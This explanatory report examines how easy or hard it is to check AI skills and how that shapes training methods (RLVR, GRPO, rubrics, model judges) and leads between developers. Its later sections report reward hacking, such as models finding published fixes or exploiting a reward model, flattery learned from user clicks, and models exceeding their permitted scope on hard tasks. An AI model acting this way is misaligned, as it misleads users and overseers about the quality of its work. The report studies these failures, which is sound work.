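# How the measurability of AI capabilities affects who leads and for how long

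## What makes an AI skill easy or hard to measure

An AI skill is measurable to the extent that someone can quickly and reliably tell whether a model has done a task well. A short program can check a model's answer to a maths problem against the known answer in a fraction of a second, but no program can settle whether a piece of legal advice was wise. AI developers rely on such checks both to train their models and to show how they compare with competitors' models. Measurability may therefore affect how large a lead one developer can build and how long others take to catch up.

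### Models, benchmarks and verifiers

A language model is a very large network of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, that produces text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes two main stages of training. In pretraining, developers train the network on billions or trillions of examples, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. This produces a base model with broad knowledge but little polish. In post-training, they adjust the base model for use by having it imitate good examples or through reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts and the training software strengthens whatever led to a high score. When an automatic check supplies the score, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Building a leading system from scratch costs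 hundreds of millions of dollars.

Some developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Others keep the weights private and sell access. The frontier is the best performance any model has reached by a given date, and the public frontier counts only released models. A follower's lag is the number of months since the frontier was at the follower's current level.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. SWE-bench Verified, a well-known example, has 500 real software problems from 12 open-source projects. The research organisation Epoch AI runs its own evaluations on the 484 problems it has validated on its systems, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page. The model receives the project's code and a description of the problem, and edits the code. Unit tests, which are small programs that check whether the code behaves as it should, then run on the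 result. These tests are the verifier, the term for whatever decides whether an answer is good. For other tasks, the verifier may be an answer key, a proof checker, another model or a person.

The same bundle of task, tools and verifier can also serve as an environment for training a model. Barber and Denain interviewed people at AI labs and at the startups that sell such environments. One startup employee estimated that customers ask for training material perhaps 10 to 20 times as often as for benchmarks.

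### The verifier's law

In July 2025, the AI researcher Jason Wei proposed in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He also predicted that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He divides verifiability into five parts.

1. Objective truth: everyone agrees which solutions are good.
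2. Fast checking: it takes a few seconds to check any one solution.
3. Checking at scale: many solutions can go through the check at once.
4. Low noise: the verdict follows the real quality of the solution as closely as possible.
5. Graded reward: one can easily rank many solutions to the same problem from worse to better.

The properties on Wei's list matter because a network learns through many small adjustments. A fast check that works at scale allows more adjustments, and a clean, graded score makes each one more informative. Andrej Karpathy, another AI researcher, made a similar argument in a passage that Willison (2025) quotes. He focuses on how far an AI can "practice" a task, which requires that it can start again, make many attempts and get an automatic reward for each. Being able to start again is a useful addition to Wei's list, because some tasks, such as a trial lawyer's closing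 speech to a jury, happen only once.

It is probably best to treat this law as a good hypothesis about training. It doesn't cover leads between companies. The mechanism is plausible, but nobody has defined units in which the proportion could hold. Wei's main evidence is that most benchmarks so far have been easy to verify and that AI has gone on to solve them. But he also remarks that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. If so, famous benchmarks include hardly any tasks that are hard to check, so they can't show that AI learns such tasks more slowly.

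### When checking is easier than solving

Sudoku is the standard example of a task that is easier to check than to solve. A solver has to try many candidates, while a checker only has to read each row, column and box once. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as computing it, since the obvious way to check is to add the numbers again. Some proposals take far longer to check than to make. Wei's example is a diet of only bison and broccoli, which would take years to test on a general population.

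These categories can shift, because someone can do the hard part of the checking in advance. With an answer key, checking a hard competition problem only requires comparing two numbers. With a good test suite, a reviewer doesn't have to read the code line by line. In *Rethinking Verifiability*, Yegon Kim calls this kind of help privileged information, meaning information that the checker has, the solver lacks, and nobody knows how to produce from the problem and the proposed solution alone. Kim argues that without the key, checking a competition answer is almost as hard as finding it, because a bare number doesn't show how it was derived. Someone still has to be paid to prepare this help, and Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly put the price of a single training task at $200 to $2,000.

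Language models can also act as verifiers, with mixed results. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) compared how accurately models solve problems with how accurately they check solutions. Sudoku, logic puzzles, school word problems and the AIME, an American mathematics competition, were relatively easy to check. For the remaining tasks, checking an answer took essentially the same knowledge as producing it. The AIME result is slightly at odds with Kim's point about answer keys. Some of the models may have been trained on similar problems, and written-out reasoning gives a checker more to work with than a number alone.

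For some tasks, nobody can write an answer key. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) uses *H(Y|X)*, the uncertainty about the right answer *Y* that remains once the question *X* is known, to define three kinds of task. A task is fully verifiable if *H(Y|X)* = 0, so that the question determines the answer. It is ideally verifiable if some uncertainty remains but extra information, such as an answer key, would remove it. It is unverifiable if competent people would still disagree, by an amount *δ*<sub>u</sub> > 0. For unverifiable tasks, no checking program that always returns the same verdict for the same answer can be right every time, and rewards based on human ratings contain noise with a variance proportional to *δ*<sub>u</sub>.

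### Three questions inside the word "measurable"

People who call an AI skill measurable may mean that outsiders can compare models on it, that a developer can train against the measure, or that a rival can copy the skill because the goal is clear. A skill can be measurable in one of these senses but not in another.

Comparing models is the least demanding use of a measure. A few hundred good questions will separate strong models from weak ones, even if an expert spent hours on each question and nobody could afford a hundred thousand of them. Training needs volume and speed, but the measure can stay private. Some developers build their environments in-house partly to keep their priorities confidential, and Barber and Denain report that exclusive rights to an environment cost about four to five times as much as shared access. A company can therefore train hard against an excellent private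 measure of, say, spreadsheet work, while the public has no way to see how far ahead the company is.

A skill could be hard to check and still easy to copy, provided that it shows in outputs a rival can obtain. In distillation, a developer trains one model to imitate the outputs of another, usually stronger, model, so the copier may not need a verifier. Conversely, a rival may know exactly what score to aim for but lack the chips to reach it.

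### Four skills rated

The rough ratings below apply Wei's five properties to four skills. Each rating is for a skill checked in a particular way.

| Property | Competition maths, with an answer key | Fixing a software bug, with a test suite | Legal research, with a scoring list written by lawyers | Choosing a research experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective truth | High: one accepted answer | Fairly high: the bug is gone or not, but engineers differ on what makes a good fix | Medium: lawyers often agree on selected questions | Low if experts judge the proposal; high if a measured result decides |
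| Fast checking | High: under a second | High: usually seconds to minutes | Medium: a model can grade quickly, a lawyer cannot | Low: hours or days to run the experiments |
| Checking at scale | High | High, given enough machines | Medium: grading scales, writing the questions does not | Low: every attempt uses costly chips |
| Low noise | High for the answer, lower for the reasoning | Medium: tests pass some bad fixes and can fail good ones | Medium | Low to medium |
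| Graded reward | Low: right or wrong | Low to medium: usually pass or fail | High: points for each item | High if the result is a number |

Competition maths is easy to measure when problems have short final answers, because they can be compared with an answer key. A written proof needs an expert to grade it, unless the model writes it in a formal language that a proof checker can process.

Bug fixing looks almost as clean, but the tests are less reliable than they seem. According to *Veritas* (2026), a paper on generating verifiers automatically, 93 developers screened 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench and flagged 61.1% of them for tests that could reject valid solutions. They discarded 68.3% of the tasks, and the 500 in SWE-bench Verified come from the rest. Tests can also be too lenient. In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the evaluation group METR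 asked four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project's code, to review 296 AI-written fixes without knowing who or what had written them. Roughly half of the fixes that passed the tests would not have been merged, even after METR corrected for inconsistency among the reviewers. That correction was large, because the maintainers accepted only 68% of the original human fixes, all of which the projects had merged years before. The AI models had no chance to respond to comments, and they date from 2024 and 2025, so the gap may well have changed since.

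How well a benchmark measures a skill also depends on which tasks it includes. Epoch AI estimates that an experienced engineer could finish about 90% of the SWE-bench Verified fixes in under an hour, and notes that the benchmark favours clearly described problems with an unambiguous solution. Many everyday engineering problems are vaguely described or have no single correct solution.

Measuring an expert skill such as legal research can take many hours of expert work. For *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 15 practising attorneys wrote and reviewed 413 questions, spending about four attorney-hours on each. Each question has a rubric, a list of criteria that an answer must meet. Attorneys who graded the same answers agreed on 83.4% of the criteria, and the model that the researchers chose as the judge matched the attorneys' majority verdict on 87.4%. Of 13 models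 released between February and June 2026, the best, Claude Opus 4.8, gave a fully correct answer to 42.9% of the questions but earned 85.4% of the available points. Legal research can therefore look nearly solved or less than half solved, depending on whether the scoring gives partial credit.

That level of agreement is also higher than legal work in general would produce, because Drozdov and colleagues kept only questions with answers objective enough for attorneys to agree on. The test leaves out strategy, negotiation and advising a client. Experts can disagree widely when grading is less structured. *SoK*, a review by Sebastian Nagl (2026) of research on grading legal answers, describes a German study in which 15 or 16 graders marked each of 15 practice exam scripts with a model solution but no points scheme. On a scale from 0 to 18, the highest and lowest grades for the same script were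 6.47 points apart on average. Rubrics narrow such gaps but don't close them. German examination law also forbids examiners to mark a defensible, consistently argued solution as wrong, so the answer key has to allow for answers its author did not think of.

Choosing a research experiment is the most instructive of the four because researchers have measured it in two different ways. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), AI safety researchers scored research proposals. Before any discussion, two researchers' preferences between a pair of proposals matched an estimated 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Agreement rose to 77% after discussion, when only the clearest and most confident preferences were kept. The best model agreed with the resulting labels 60% of the time.

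*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) avoids relying on opinion by running the experiments. The model under test decides what to try, a fixed coding agent carries it out, and a score on hidden data measures how well the work went. A model that reaches the expert's score with half the computing time counts as twice as good. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 times the best human attempts, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. AI is therefore ahead of the experts on this test, although it is behind them on Baig and colleagues' test. The two tests differ in subject and in the models they cover, so the whole contrast can't be attributed to checkability. But Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose tasks that were easy to verify and gave quick feedback, and they gave the model the research problem. Choosing a problem worth solving may be the harder part of the skill to check, and the test doesn't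 cover it. Even on these easily verified tasks, each attempt could use 40 hours on a high-end chip.

Both the legal test and the experiment test became possible because their designers left out the parts nobody could score. A measured lead in "law" or "research" is therefore a lead in the more checkable part of that field. The table's columns also don't all rank the skills in the same order. Choosing experiments can do better than competition maths on graded reward, though Wei points out that averaging pass-or-fail verdicts over many examples produces a graded score.

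### The claim and its rivals

The hypothesis is that leads fade faster on skills that are easy to check. The reasoning is that a follower with a cheap and reliable verifier can see how far behind it is and train directly towards the target, even if it doesn't know how the leader got there. Without such a verifier, it has to find experts, wait for results or learn from its own users.

A better verifier can speed up the leader's training as well as the follower's, so by itself it does little to shorten a lead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a leader needs 10 months to train a skill, and that a follower starts 4 months later and needs 12. The follower finishes 6 months behind. If a better verifier halves both training times, the leader finishes in month 5 and the follower in month 10. The lag is still 5 months, 4 of which come from the late start. Easy checking shortens a lead substantially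 only if it helps followers more than leaders or lets them start sooner.

Factors other than measurability could also explain why followers lag less on some skills, most obviously computing power. A follower with fewer chips will be slower at most things, and it may use the chips it has on a few skills. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) raises the possibility that open-weight developers concentrate on central areas such as coding and neglect many other economically valuable ones. Lags would then be short on coding because followers put their resources there. Some followers may also train for benchmark scores that overstate their models' real abilities, in which case the lead has shrunk in the scores but not in ability.

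Secrecy could matter more than either. If a leader hides its methods or does not release its best model, followers start late however easy the skill is to check. The age of a skill could also matter, because any skill should get cheaper to reproduce as methods spread, chips improve and stronger models become available to learn from. Maths and coding were the first skills that developers trained in this way at scale, so followers have had the most time to catch up on the skills that are easiest to check.

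Another possibility is that catching up has little to do with automatic checking. In *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, Raman, Fang and Chen (2026) model developers as competitors who divide their investment among several skills, and show that diminishing returns can leave many of them close together at the frontier. They also examined data from LM Arena, a public ranking based on people's votes between pairs of answers, with no answer key. They found that developers improved most in the categories where they were behind, while keeping some distinct strengths. Epoch AI has observed that benchmark scores in nominally different fields rise and fall together. If one general ability drives most of these scores, lags should be similar across skills, and measurability would mainly affect what outsiders can see.

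A fair comparison would track the same developers on two skills that frontier models acquired at about the same time, one easy to check and one hard. It would use tests that none of the developers had trained their models on.

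## How developers train skills that a program can check

The Chinese developer DeepSeek introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). By 2026 it had become the de facto standard algorithm for RLVR, or training against an automatic verifier, according to *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

### One round of training

A round of GRPO has four steps.

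1. The model writes a group of answers to one question. The answers differ because the model picks each token (a word or piece of a word) partly at random.
2. The verifier scores every answer, usually 1 for right and 0 for wrong.
3. The training software compares each score with the group's average.
4. The software adjusts the model's weights so that above-average answers become more likely and below-average answers less likely.

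The comparison in step 3 gives each answer *i* a number, its advantage:

*A*<sub>i</sub> = (*r*<sub>i</sub> − mean(*r*)) / std(*r*)

Here *r*<sub>i</sub> is the answer's score, and the mean and standard deviation cover the whole group. Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are right. The mean is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each right answer gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong answer gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. The same sum for other groups of eight gives:

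| Right answers out of 8 | Advantage of each right answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to reward | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none to discourage |

Training strongly reinforces a rare success. But if all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the comparison. The formula then gives 0/0, which the software has to treat as zero. *DRA-GRPO* (2025) describes a later variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, but that doesn't help here because the numerator is still zero.

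In the basic version of GRPO, every token in an answer receives the same advantage, so training also reinforces any mistaken step in an answer that happened to come out right. The method is appealing because it needs less memory and compute than PPO, an older algorithm. PPO uses a second network, about as large as the model, to estimate the expected score, while GRPO uses the group's average score. GRPO also limits how much a single update can gain from changing an answer's probability, and it penalises the model for drifting too far from a reference copy.

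### Tasks at the right difficulty

A model learns nothing from a group of answers that are all right or all wrong, so developers have to match the difficulty of tasks to the model. Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks that a model solves at least 2–3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. One suggested dropping a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time. At a 2% success rate, a group of 16 answers has only a 28% chance of containing a right one, while a group of 64 has a 73% chance. Learning from hard tasks therefore takes a lot of computing, even if checking the answers takes none.

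Training with a verifier favours the developer with the stronger starting model. Suppose a leader and a follower buy the same thousand hard problems. If the leader's model can already solve a few per cent of them, training can begin at once. If the follower's model solves none, it learns nothing from them, even with the same perfect verifier. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) identifies this as the reason standard reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) tends to stay within the base model's range, and argues that a well-ordered sequence of problems can extend that range. The follower can use such a sequence or start by training its model to imitate worked solutions, but either requires extra work before the verifier becomes useful.

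### DeepSeek-R1 and the spread of the method

RLVR became common knowledge in January 2025, when *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) described how to train a model of the same kind as OpenAI's o1. OpenAI had previewed o1, the model that began this wave of training, about four months earlier. The DeepSeek team started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters and had been trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. For a first version, R1-Zero, they skipped the usual stage of training the model to imitate human-written solutions and went straight to GRPO.

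At each training step, R1-Zero generated 16 answers to each of 32 questions, and training ran for 10,400 steps. The reward gave equal weight to a correct result and to laying out the reasoning and answer in the required format, but it did not score the reasoning itself. R1-Zero's average score on the 2024 AIME, with one attempt per problem, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Combining 16 attempts by majority vote raised it to 86.7%. During training, the answers grew longer, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common.

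R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese and English. To produce R1, the team added a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, about 800,000 further examples to imitate, and more reinforcement learning. R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME, hardly more than R1-Zero, so most of its maths ability had come from the simple loop with an answer key. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a model judges which of two answers is better, R1 scored 87.6%, up from 24.7% for R1-Zero.

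The team had to build some of its verifiers. It collected 5,151 programming problems from Codeforces and 2,504 from AtCoder, two competition sites that do not publish their test cases. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote candidate tests, and the team kept those that accepted known correct programs and rejected known faulty ones.

Guo and colleagues made little use of reinforcement learning on software engineering because each evaluation took too long. They report no great improvement in that skill over DeepSeek-V3, the company's earlier model built on the same base. This fits Wei's point about fast checking well, since the developer and base model were the same for competition maths and software engineering. But it is a single case, and the two skills differ in many ways besides how quickly a program can check the results.

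### What more training buys

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested how far the recipe scales. They trained one copy of a 14-billion-parameter model on 48,000 maths problems and another on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. They fitted curves to the first 200 steps, then continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the computing time. The curves predicted later results well in maths and less well in coding and planning. The maths-only model kept improving by about the same amount for each proportional increase in computing, while the model with added code began to level off. A developer can thus predict maths results a little way ahead, at least at this scale, but can't tell from a short run where improvement will stop.

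The starting model also matters. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, tested this in chess, where a program can check every move. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, then applied reinforcement learning to chess puzzles. How well a model predicted unseen games after pretraining was a good guide to its puzzle score after reinforcement learning. Models with more pretraining also improved faster. A 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text showed the same pattern. These models are all far smaller than frontier models. If the result holds at frontier scale, a follower that copies the leader's reinforcement learning exactly will still trail if it starts from a weaker pretrained model.

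Researchers also disagree about whether RLVR teaches a model new abilities or makes it more reliable at what it could already do. The usual evidence compares pass@1, the share of problems a model solves in one attempt, with pass@k, the share it solves at least once in *k* attempts. Cheng and colleagues found that training often raised pass@1 but lowered pass@1024, especially in maths. The trained model was more reliable, but it solved fewer problems than the base model when both had 1,024 attempts at each. On BoxNet, a puzzle the base model rarely solved, pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%.

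*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces such losses to problems that the base model solves only occasionally, where training can settle on a wrong approach before the rare right one turns up. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) proves, for a simplified model of training, that when different problems need different strategies, any gain in pass@1 must lower the success rate on some problem. But part of the evidence is unreliable. Base models tend to ramble, so a limit on answer length cuts off more of their attempts, and *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) shows that this can make a loss appear where there is none or hide a real one.

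Shen and colleagues, who could look at individual moves, found that on easy puzzles, training mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred, while on hard ones it sometimes brought out correct moves that the model had almost never made. RLVR probably does both, in proportions that depend on the task and the starting model. Better reliability is a real lead when users want one dependable answer, however training produced it. The range of approaches a model might try matters more for an unsolved maths problem, where a checker can pick out the one good attempt in a thousand.

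### FrontierMath Tier 4

AI models have improved quickly on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of a benchmark of original math problems whose answers a program can check. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* estimates that a typical FrontierMath problem would take a specialist several hours, and the hardest ones several days. The best model scored about 5% when the tier came out in July 2025. GPT-5.2 Pro later raised the record from 19% to 31% (Epoch AI, *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*), and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38% (Epoch AI, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and solved the last problem that had defeated every AI. Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位, *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, 2026).

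Those scores don't all come from the same version of the test. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 12 of the roughly 50 Tier 4 problems and removed another 7. A model that solved every problem correctly might have scored well below 98% on the old version, so these changes could explain some of the late jump. The overall rise is too large for them to explain most of it.

OpenAI paid for the benchmark and had access to 28 of the original 48 problems, with solutions. However, GPT-5.4 Pro solved only 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it couldn't. The difference was not statistically significant, and cheating would produce the opposite pattern.

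Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scored 87.8% on the revised tier, according to OpenAI figures that the software company Vellum reprinted. With one model at 98% and another close to 90%, the test has little room left to show who leads or by how much.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Lean, the most prominent proof checker in this work, is a programming language in which people or models write out proofs in full. A program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the ones before. Lean can therefore check attempts at problems that nobody has solved, whereas FrontierMath requires problems whose answers someone already knows.

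In August 2026 OpenAI released solutions to ten open mathematics problems, which an internal version of Astra had found and then written up in Lean. The commentator Zvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes the company's estimate that the tokens needed to find all ten solutions would cost roughly $2,000 at an existing model's prices. OpenAI had also tried other major problems and failed to solve them.

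The largest result came on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Alpöge had found it with the company's model, Claude. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, too many for anyone to read, but the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after several independent checks. Without a proof checker, accepting a proof of that size could have taken years. Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, also confirmed a 76,000-line version posted on 25 November. October's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption about how hard certain logic problems are, also came with a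 Lean proof.

Such results show that AI can now achieve some very difficult goals when a program can confirm success. They don't show how much of the ability came from RLVR, from pretraining, or from running the model for a long time.

A proof checker's kernel confirms that a proof establishes the statement written in Lean, but a person still has to check that the statement expresses the intended conjecture. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* also lists extra assumptions declared as axioms, and placeholders that let unfinished steps through, as things to inspect. Loeffler and Stoll had already written a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis for Mathlib, Lean's shared library, in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025). Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) notes that Lean gets easier and faster to use as the library grows. Anyone can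 build on the library, so a leader that adds to it also helps its rivals.

Developers can't use Lean to determine which questions are worth asking or within reach. Alpöge guided the approach to the Riemann hypothesis until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). After OpenAI named its ten problems in August, people found that other models could solve some of them, even without hints, so part of OpenAI's lead had come from thinking to try those problems.

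A problem can still be hard when a program can check solutions perfectly. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom had five AI systems attempt 68 of the open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős in Lean, with $300 to spend on each problem. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% and the other four solved none. Wei's law covers only solvable tasks, and nobody knows in advance which open problems a given model can solve on a given budget.

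### When the test and the task come apart

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior scores well, including ways of passing the test without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. A model asked to fix a bug might look up the published solution or read later versions of the project that contain the fix. The verifier accepts the result, and training makes the shortcut more likely. Barber and Denain's interviewees named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of a training environment. One founder said closing such gaps takes many rounds of revision.

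While training R1, Guo and colleagues used a reward model for general requests, a network trained to predict which answers people would find helpful. The reward model's score kept rising while the results on Codeforces problems fell. Some of that fall might have come from spending training time on other things, but they attribute it to the model exploiting flaws in the reward. They responded by using the reward model only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. They had already avoided learned reward models for maths and code.

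OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports progress on a related fault, in which a model goes beyond its permitted scope when a task is difficult or impossible. In a test, GPT-5.6 Sol did this 48% of the time without production safeguards, and Astra never did. The test doesn't measure whether a model fools a grader, so it is only indirect evidence about reward hacking.

Verifiers also sometimes reject correct answers. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that in January 2026 the organization found its grader had been marking correct answers to one Tier 4 problem as wrong. Such an error lowers a model's benchmark score by a point or two, but in training it would teach the model to avoid the right answer.

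### What a follower still has to pay for

A published test shows every developer what to aim at. In competition maths, developers can also easily turn that target into training tasks. A follower can't train on FrontierMath's private problems, but it can write or buy similar ones, and the training algorithm has been public since 2024. Training on office software takes more work, because someone has to build a working copy of the program before a model can practise on it. The industry research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that a replica of a website costs about $20,000 and reports that OpenAI bought hundreds of them. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees said a good copy of a complex product such as Slack costs about $300,000.

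Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Computing costs more, with a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research computing in 2026. They also cite an estimate from Mechanize, a company that builds training tasks, that developers spend around $2,400 on computing for each task they train on, which is more than most tasks cost to buy. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* concludes that developers should pay for better tasks. Mechanize's business depends on them doing so, but the reasoning still makes sense, because a badly built task wastes the computing spent on it.

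The training run itself can be cheap. DeepSeek reported using 147,000 chip-hours for R1, or $294,000 at a rental price of $2 an hour. About two-thirds of that went on R1-Zero. The total excludes the base model, earlier experiments and salaries, so a rival without a comparable base model couldn't have repeated the work for that price. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports about 1.4 million chip-hours of reinforcement learning in another developer's full pipeline, nearly ten times as much. That was 17% of the pipeline's computing, excluding training data generation, and the paper predicts that the share will grow as models write longer answers and take on tasks with many steps.

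Trailing labs face a technical obstacle as well as a financial one. One founder told Barber and Denain that these labs tend to use environments to produce examples for their models to imitate, rather than for reinforcement learning, because a large reinforcement learning system is hard to get working.

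## How developers measure and train skills that a program cannot check

A program can mark a million attempts against an answer key for almost nothing. A legal memo or a page layout has no answer key, so developers need another way to score it. The cheapest is to record users' clicks, and the most expensive is to wait and see how the work turns out. Any of these scores can be used with GRPO, the training method that works for maths, because it needs only a number for each answer, but how far developers can trust that number depends on where it came from.

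### Votes by users

People see two answers to the same request, without knowing which model wrote which, and pick the one they prefer. A rating system then turns many such votes into one number per model. On the usual Elo scale, borrowed from chess, a model rated *R*<sub>A</sub> should beat one rated *R*<sub>B</sub> with probability

*P* = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(*R*<sub>B</sub> − *R*<sub>A</sub>)/400</sup>)

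In AA-3D, a test run by the evaluation company Artificial Analysis, models build interactive 3D scenes and human graders choose the ones they prefer. GPT-6.2 Astra leads with 1318 and Claude Fable 5.2 has 1271, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). On the usual scale, a 47-point gap means graders prefer Astra's scene to Fable's about 57% of the time.

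A training run produces far too many answers for people to vote on each one, so developers train a reward model to predict the votes. The reward model gives each answer a score *r*. For every recorded vote, the training software adjusts it to reduce

−log σ(*r*<sub>preferred</sub> − *r*<sub>rejected</sub>), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*z*</sup>)

If the two scores are 2 and 1, the reward model predicts that 73% of people would choose the first answer. Reinforcement learning then uses the score *r* as the reward, and the language model learns to write whatever raises it.

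Voters reward what pleases them at the time and rarely check facts. In April 2025 OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the rewards for an update of its GPT-4o model. Users who tried the update before its release seemed to like it, but it flattered people so heavily that OpenAI withdrew it within days. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the clicks had probably weakened another reward signal that had limited flattery. A developer can also tune a model to win on a public voting site, so votes are an unreliable guide to who leads.

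### Grading by another model

A model judge reads the request, the answer, and instructions on what to look for, then returns a score or a preference. It works in seconds and costs far less than a person, so developers can use it inside a reinforcement learning loop.

Model judges make systematic errors. *DesignTaste* (2026), a benchmark of visual design, cites 2023 research on three biases: judges can favour an answer because of its position, because it is long, or because they wrote it. Position bias is the easiest to deal with, since the tester can ask twice with the order swapped. Length bias requires adjusting the scores, as OpenAI does on HealthBench Professional, a medical test, where GPT-6 Astra scored 63.4% after the adjustment and Claude Fable 5 scored 60.9%.

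A judge's bias toward its own output is a bigger problem when comparing companies. OpenAI ran the Claude models on that medical test itself and used its own GPT-5.4 as the judge. Nothing suggests that OpenAI set out to favour its model, but a lead of 2.5 points is small enough that the judge's bias toward a particular writing style could explain it.

These biases do more damage in training than in testing, because a test samples a model's habits once, while reinforcement learning finds whatever the judge overrates and trains the model to repeat it. This happened with the reward model that DeepSeek used for R1. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi suspects something similar in GPT-6.2 Astra, which seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, even when the user wanted something else. Artificial Analysis ranks Astra second overall, but at Every, a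 30-person company that tries new models on its own writing, design and coding, nobody who tested Astra switched back to it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded that the company had more work to do to make its models nice to work with.

These are impressions, and they don't show what caused the problem. Zvi also quotes people who were pleased with Astra on hard problems. One said it could prove things that Claude Opus 5.5 could not, and another said it had finished a maths project after two months of work with Opus 5.5. The split is roughly what one would expect if Astra's training had relied on graders that can recognise a correct proof but can't tell a good page from one that merely looks good.

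### Rubrics written by experts

With a rubric, an expert does the judging in advance, and a model then only has to decide whether an answer meets each item. The reward for an answer is usually the weighted share of items it meets:

*r* = Σ *w*<sub>j</sub>*c*<sub>j</sub> / Σ *w*<sub>j</sub>

Here *c*<sub>j</sub> is 1 if the answer meets item *j* and 0 if not, and *w*<sub>j</sub> is the item's weight. Suppose a rubric for a question about chest pain gives 5 points for telling the patient to seek emergency care, 3 for asking about current medicines and 2 for plain language. An answer that does the first and last scores 7/10 = 0.7. Partial credit also helps when every answer is poor. If a model fails a hard maths problem eight times out of eight under right-or-wrong scoring, all eight attempts get the same score, so GRPO has no differences to learn from. Eight poor medical answers will usually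 meet different numbers of rubric items, so the model can still learn which was least bad.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues tested the idea in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025). They had a strong language model write rubrics from reference answers, then used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions. On HealthBench, it scored up to about 30% higher, in relative terms, than a model trained on a judge's overall rating. In their best version, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single score, which replaced the formula above. This may have worked better because fixed weights fit some answers badly.

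HealthBench has graders score 5,000 health conversations against rubrics written by physicians, which gives an advantage to a model that this method has trained to cover the items on a medical checklist. The gain shows that training with rubrics can teach a model to satisfy rubrics in the same field, but it does not show whether patients would be better off.

A rubric also covers only the errors that its writer foresaw. Harvey, which sells AI tools to lawyers, has a benchmark with 120 private tasks from 24 areas of legal practice, and a panel of three judges grades each piece of work item by item. The current version also checks the work against the source documents, as Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* explains. Work that meets every rubric item still gets no credit if it contains a material fabrication, such as a citation to a case that doesn't exist.

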